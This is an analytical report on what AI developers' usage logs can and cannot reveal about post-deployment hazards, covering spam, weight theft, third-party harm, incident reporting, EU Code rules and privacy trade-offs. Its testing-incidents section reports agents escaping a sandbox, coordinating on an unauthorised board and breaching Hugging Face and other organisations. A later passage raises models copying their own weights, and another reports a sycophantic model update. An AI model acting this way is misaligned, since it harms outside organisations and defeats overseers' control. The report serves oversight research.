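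This was an easy test of whether a forecast carries over to new users, because the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the test set and nearly every original request must have had rewordings in both. New users could change the risk just by asking the same things in different words. The study found that polite-looking rewordings could change a model's probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the riskiest of the 25 rewordings raised the probability for Microsoft's Phi-4 model from about one in a million to 19%.

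Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, with fresh queries. The forecast would then account for new users and tools soon after they appeared, but it would still give no warning of a failure on the first day or before release.

### Incidents during testing

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model. According to Engadget, the agents escaped from their isolated environment while looking for a solution to an evaluation problem. They then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and into other services.

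The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) says the company found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. The public knew about the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its tests.

No customer took part, so even a perfect search of customer logs would have found nothing. OpenAI had evidence of the hazard in its own systems but did not recognise it in time. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

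Anthropic's tests caused similar harm. On July 30, the company disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). The models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one that Anthropic used only internally. The earliest evaluations took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

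Developers can learn about such hazards from their own employees' use of agents. In part of the July 2026 study, Williams and colleagues worked with about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. An agent may call tools hundreds of times in one session, and its actions can change files or send requests to other systems. The researchers couldn't safely let an unreleased model repeat those actions on live systems, because it might cause the harm they were trying to predict. Instead, they had another model imitate the tools' responses, using the original records and a copy of the code.

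A model asked to pick the real session from a pair, one real and one simulated, chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Simulations with GPT-5.4 also produced rates of misaligned behaviour similar to those in the real staff records. The researchers then used the method to predict the rates for GPT-5.5 before its deployment.

Records of employees' use of an agent can show how it misbehaves during ordinary work, before any customer has used it. They are much less useful for predicting misuse, because staff trying to finish a coding task have little reason to ask for what an attacker would.

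## Which hazards usage logs cannot show, class by class

Four questions determine whether a developer could learn about a hazard from its usage logs:

- Service: does the harmful activity pass through this developer's service?
- Record: does the developer keep a record that its analysts can search?
- Recognition: can analysts recognise the harm in one record or in a group of records?
- Timing: does the harm appear early enough, and often enough, for the developer to act?

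A hazard that arises outside the developer's service, or that goes unrecorded, is not in the usage data, so no analysis of that data can find it. A recorded hazard can still go unrecognized because it looks like something else. When the problem is timing, the developer finds the hazard only after the damage is done or sees too few cases to learn from.

A case has to pass all four tests, so the chances multiply:

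chance of finding a case in time = s × k × r × t

The chance that a developer finds a case in time is the product of four chances: that the case takes place on the service (s), that the developer then has a searchable record of it (k), that analysts recognise the recorded case (r), and that they do so in time (t). If 10% of attackers use the service, k is 80%, and r and t are both 50%, the developer finds 2% of attackers in time. Perfect record-keeping would raise that to only 2.5%, and perfect recognition to 4%. Even a developer that perfected everything under its control would miss the 90% of attackers who work elsewhere.

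A failure is structural if no change to the developer's own records or methods could remove it. Keeping records longer, linking them better or improving detection could fix the other failures. In the table, a dash means the hazard failed an earlier test.

| Hazard | Service | Record | Recognition | Timing | Could better data repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated spam accounts | Yes | Usually | Yes, as a group | Usually | Little to repair |
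| Single catastrophic misuse | Perhaps | Usually | If it resembles a known harm | Often too late | Partly |
| Misuse on other models | No | – | – | – | No |
| Theft of model weights | No | – | – | – | No |
| Capabilities not yet released | No customer use | – | – | – | No |
| Harm summed over many harmless conversations | Yes | Usually | Only across conversations | Usually | Mostly |
| Slow harm to a user | Yes | Partly | Only across months | Sometimes | Partly |
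| Harm to third parties | The conversation only | Usually | Rarely | Rarely | A little |
| Agent actions inside customers' products | Partly | Often not | In fragments | Sometimes | Mostly |

### Spam networks and single attacks

Usage logs are good at revealing coordinated spam. The accounts have to keep using the service to produce their text, and spammers keep costs down by producing similar messages, which makes the accounts easy to group. Each message does little damage, so a developer can learn from the first ten thousand and still prevent most of the harm. However, a spammer could spread the work over several providers so that no single developer had enough similar accounts to notice. Logs are also good at revealing common faults in a model, such as a tendency to refuse harmless questions in one language.

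A single catastrophic misuse, such as one person's preparations for a biological attack, gives the developer no earlier cases to learn from. If attacks of some kind would happen on the service once every ten years on average, there is a 74% chance that three years of logs contain none, even with perfect detection. An analyst who initially gave a 50% chance to this rate and a 50% chance to such attacks never happening should lower the first probability only to 43% after seeing no attacks in those three years.

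A classifier may still block such an attack if it resembles a known harm. Better detection therefore helps somewhat, but only against attackers who use the service and rely on familiar methods.

Incident databases, which collect reports of harm from any AI system, cover more services than one developer's usage logs. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many of these databases rely on voluntary reports and may favour the events that get the most public attention over the most likely or most severe. The databases also can't include events that have never happened.

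For such events, researchers can build a risk model. Ziosi and colleagues describe one method that divides an attack into steps, estimates each step's chance of success without AI, and uses test results to judge how much AI changes it. Usage logs could supply some of the inputs, such as how often people ask for help with a particular step. But small errors multiply across steps. An attack with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, works about 3% of the time. If AI raises each chance to 60%, the attack works about 8% of the time, so an error of ten percentage points at each step would change the overall estimate by a factor of about 2.5.

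Where there is no historical data, researchers may have to ask experts for estimates. Experts can all be wrong in the same direction, especially if they have read the same few scenarios, and a risk model leaves out any route to disaster that its makers didn't think of.

### Hazards with no customer to observe

A developer's usage logs cannot show misuse of another company's model, because the developer does not serve that model. Somebody else may have the missing records, though. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024), in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, distinguish the company that develops a model from the host that runs it and the company that builds an application on it. A cloud provider that hosts an open-weight model still processes the usage data, but when people run the model on their own hardware, the hosts are small and scattered,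 and collecting their data at scale would be difficult.

Governments could therefore learn something about open-weight models from the large hosts, for example by asking how much use comes from each industry. Stein and colleagues note that voluntary requests may introduce their own selection bias, because some companies will cooperate more than others. A host whose customers mostly want to avoid scrutiny has the least reason to cooperate.

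Evidence about privately run models has to come from outside, as with the scans for exposed servers. Investigators could also look for hidden marks in a model's output, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) say in *International AI Safety Report* that people can remove or forge these marks with fairly simple processing. A count of marked material would therefore mostly measure output from people who didn't take care to remove the marks.

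Usage logs cannot show the theft of model weights. The weights are a trained model's parameters, which its developer stores as files, and a thief can copy them without sending the model a prompt. Anything the thief then does with them happens on other machines, outside the developer's logs, so keeping the logs for longer would not help. Logs can reveal illicit distillation, because training a copy on a model's answers requires a large number of prompts.

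Evidence of weight theft is in security records, such as who opened the files and how much data left the network. If the weights fill one terabyte, copying them out in a day takes about 93 megabits per second. Copying them out over 100 days takes less than one megabit per second, which would be much easier to hide in ordinary traffic. Security monitoring is therefore more likely to detect fast thefts than slow ones.

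Hidden marks in the model's answers might expose a criminal who sold access to the stolen model, but they wouldn't expose a government that kept the model secret.

A model might copy its own weights. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, counts this as a cybersecurity breach and includes AI models among possible insider threats. If the model did this while working as an agent for the developer's staff, the commands might appear in internal usage logs. In that one case, better internal records and monitoring could help.

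Capabilities that a developer hasn't released are missing from customer logs because no customer has used them. Staff records and tests can fill part of the gap, as the testing incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that testers may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will have. The model can then look less capable in tests than it is.

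Outsiders have even less evidence about models that companies use only internally. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* explains that the Code does not cover these models, because the EU's AI Act applies to models placed on the European market. A company could therefore use a highly capable model for its own research for months without having to report on it under the Code.

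### Harm spread over many conversations

Some harms consist entirely of conversations that look acceptable individually. Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers by faking visitors' clicks. To tell the difference, Anthropic developed a monitoring method called hierarchical summarization. It summarises each interaction, then summarises the summaries, which can reveal a pattern across many clicks. The method can therefore fix the failure to recognise a click farm that works through one account.

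The problem is harder when the conversations come from unrelated people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose thousands of recruiters use the same model to screen job applications, and it recommends 10% of applicants from one ethnic group but only 9% of equally qualified applicants from another. No single recommendation looks wrong. An analyst would need about 13,500 applications from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among a million applicants from the second group, 10,000 would miss out on a recommendation because of the bias.

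A large developer would have enough records, but the analyst would have to compare applicants by ethnicity, not just group the records by similarity. The log may reveal ethnicity only through applicants' names, which Clio's privacy protections are meant to remove. The log also might not contain the recruiter's final decision.

Researchers can instead send the model CVs that differ only in the name. This gives clear evidence of whether the name affects the model's response, but it detects only the kinds of bias the researchers thought to test. Their instructions may also differ from those real recruiters write.

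Other harms of this kind become visible only when somebody adds up usage across companies. A hospital may sensibly use one AI system for a task, but if most hospitals use the same system, one fault could disrupt them all. Stein and colleagues suggest collecting usage data by industry to find this dependence. Surveys such as the US Census Bureau's can cover companies whichever provider they use, but a manager filling in the form may not know which model the company's purchased software uses.

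To detect slow harm to one person, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, a developer needs to link that person's conversations over time rather than link different accounts. If the change takes six months, a developer that has deleted the first five months of logs will miss it, and so will one that kept them but studies each conversation separately.

Longer retention and linked histories would fix both problems, but the logs would still omit the rest of the person's life. Someone who writes less to friends and more to a chatbot may be withdrawing from those friends, or may have moved to a time zone where they are harder to reach. Repeated surveys of the same people could help distinguish these cases, though those who become most isolated may also be the most likely to drop out.

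### Harm to people outside the conversation

When someone uses a model to harm a third party, usage logs record the conversation, but the harm happens outside the service. A fraud victim may not know that the fraudster used AI, and is even less likely to know which model. Better detection in the logs can help only when the text reveals the user's purpose.

Police reports, court cases and complaints from victims can supply what usage logs leave out, but they over-represent crimes that people notice and think worth reporting. A woman who finds a fake nude image of herself will probably recognise the harm, but a job applicant has no way of knowing that a biased model rejected them.

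Even when a victim comes forward, the log may no longer exist. Suppose victims take an average of 90 days to discover a fraud, with delays following an exponential distribution, the standard model for events that are equally likely to happen on any day. If the developer keeps conversations for T days, the chance that the relevant one still exists when the victim discovers the fraud is

1 − e^(−T/90)

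That chance is 28% with 30 days of retention and 86% with 180 days. Longer retention therefore makes it easier to investigate a known crime, but it does not reveal a crime that nobody reports.

Agents inside customers' products create a different gap, because the model developer's logs may not show whether an agent's decision was right or took effect. If a shop's agent decides to refund £40, for example, the developer may have a record of that decision but not of whether the buyer deserved the money or whether the shop's software stopped the payment. The developer can have even less information when the agent's requests aren't linked to each other or the customer uses zero data retention.

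Customers also differ in how they set up their agents. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, point out that software built on an API may lack the safeguards in the developer's own chat product. They found little or no published research on how many customers add safeguards or how well the safeguards work. Results from ChatGPT or Claude.ai may therefore be a poor guide to how the same models behave inside other companies' products.

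Developers could fix much of this by giving each piece of agent work an identifier that links its requests, and by writing contracts that require customers to report serious faults. Stein and colleagues also propose identifiers that tell outsiders when they are dealing with an agent and which developer is responsible for it. If the customer runs the model on its own hardware, though, the gap is structural, because the developer receives no data.

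Customers' reports could make the most careful companies look the worst. Suppose two companies' agents each make 100 serious mistakes. The first company notices 80 and reports 60, while the second notices 10 and reports 5. A developer that ranked its customers by reported mistakes would investigate the first company before the second, even though the second misses far more of its agents' mistakes.

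### Asking the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes a permanent system through which people could report problems with a particular AI product. An administrator would collect the reports, look for patterns over time, and act when the patterns met certain conditions. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.

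The template is the US system for reporting suspected side effects of vaccines. One report of heart inflammation after a vaccination is weak evidence that the vaccine caused it, but an unusual number of similar reports can prompt a proper study. Dai and colleagues know of no such system in mainstream use for AI. Incident databases mostly collect separate news events about many different products, while Clio analyses ordinary conversations that nobody has complained about.

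Users' complaints have already exposed a problem with a model once, without a formal reporting system. In the third week of April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. People complained online that the new version endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged users to stop taking their medication, and OpenAI reversed the update by April 29. The company presumably had many of these conversations in its logs, but according to Dai and colleagues, it noticed the problem because enough people posted about it.

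That problem was well suited to social media because it affected users of every kind and the worst examples were funny or shocking. A model that gave subtly wrong advice to people with one uncommon disease might never attract the same attention. A permanent reporting system would make such complaints easier to collect, but people would still have to recognise the harm and bother to report it.

The number of reports can also change when the amount of harm does not. Suppose a chatbot harms 1,000 people a month, 20% of them notice, and 10% of those who notice file a report. The reporting system receives 20 reports a month. If a news story doubles the share who notice and triples the share of those people who report, it receives 120. An administrator might wrongly conclude that a recent update had made the chatbot six times as dangerous.

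Usage logs can help interpret incident reports. Stein and colleagues want governments to connect information about where companies use models, how people use the applications, and which incidents and wider effects follow. Suppose people report 30 incidents involving medical advice and ten involving legal advice, and usage logs show 30 million medical conversations and one million legal ones. Legal advice then has fewer reported incidents but ten times as many per conversation.

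These comparisons require people to agree on what counts as a conversation and what counts as an incident, and to identify the model involved. Ziosi and colleagues still list systematically linking these kinds of data as an unsolved problem.

Developers' published misuse figures also depend on how well each developer detects misuse. A company that closes 10,000 accounts may just have better investigators than one that closes 100, but readers may think it has more criminals. Stein and colleagues warn that requiring such figures could encourage companies to detect less. Checks by outside investigators would reduce that incentive, but the investigators would need access to the logs.

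### What the EU Code requires after release

The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of the most advanced models. The chairs who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to face these duties, according to their statement published with *Safety & Security Chapter*, Future of Life Institute's online edition of the text. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the start of enforcement.

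Companies that sign this chapter must keep monitoring a model after its release. The Code of Practice suggests eleven ways to do this, including anonymous reporting channels, regular talks with the people affected, and searches of public forums and known malware. Companies must consider these examples but don't have to use all of them. They must also give outside evaluators free access to the most capable versions on the market, including those with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe.

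For serious incidents, companies must also look beyond their own records, to sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must tell users and other companies in the supply chain how to report incidents directly. The deadlines for a first report to the authorities depend on the harm:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
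| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

These reporting rules are much better at bringing known incidents to regulators than at revealing unknown ones, because the deadlines start when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. A theft that nobody detects never starts the five-day period, and a death counts only if somebody connects it to the model.

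The duty to search outside sources helps, but press reports have their own bias, and the company has to decide whether a reported harm involved its model. Strauss and colleagues argue that developers are best placed to understand the risks of their products but have financial and reputational reasons to play them down.

The Code requires companies to keep their documentation of incidents, not every conversation, for at least five years. A company can't document a conversation that it deleted before learning of the harm. A recital (an introductory statement of the Code's reasoning) in the Future of Life Institute's edition says that companies need to start keeping track beforehand because relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. The Code doesn't specify how much they should record about people who have done nothing wrong.

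### The cost of seeing more

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and employers. Linking one user's conversations over time could reveal harm that develops slowly, but it could also expose a pregnancy, a plan to leave a violent partner or a journalist's source. A court could order the developer to hand over the linked records, or a thief could steal them.

Each extension of retention also tends to bring less benefit than the last. In the fraud example, extending retention from 30 days to 180 raised the chance that the conversation still existed from 28% to 86%. Extending it to 360 days would raise that chance only to 98%, and the developer would hold twice as many days of everybody's conversations.

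More monitoring can reduce how much attacker activity a developer finds. Suppose 10% of attackers use a service and the developer has searchable records of 60% of their activity, so it can search 6% of all attackers' activity. If longer retention raises the 60% to 90% but 40% of those attackers leave, the developer can search only 5.4%.

Stein and colleagues recommend letting as few employees as possible see personal data, and removing or concealing as much of it as possible. A developer could go further by deleting the text and keeping only a monthly score for each user, such as how often the person asked the chatbot to make a decision. Tracking dependence this way would require much less private information. But a score measures only what its designers thought of in advance, so the developer would lose the main advantage of bottom-up analysis, and analysts could not return to the old conversations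 when they learned of a new kind of harm.

Keeping full text only for flagged conversations has a similar drawback, because the flags reflect harms the developer already recognises. Keeping a small random sample for longer would preserve some unfamiliar cases with less loss of privacy, but it would miss nearly all the rare ones.

For slow harm, a panel of paid volunteers may be a better compromise. A developer could ask several thousand people for permission to keep their conversations for a year and survey them every month. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, as the Character.AI users who donated their chats did, and they may write differently because they know researchers will read the conversations. But the developer could detect some of the bias by inviting people at random and comparing basic account data for those who accept and those who decline.

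None of these measures would help with theft of weights, misuse of other models or unreleased capabilities. For those hazards, a developer would do better to spend the money on security, outside investigations and testing.
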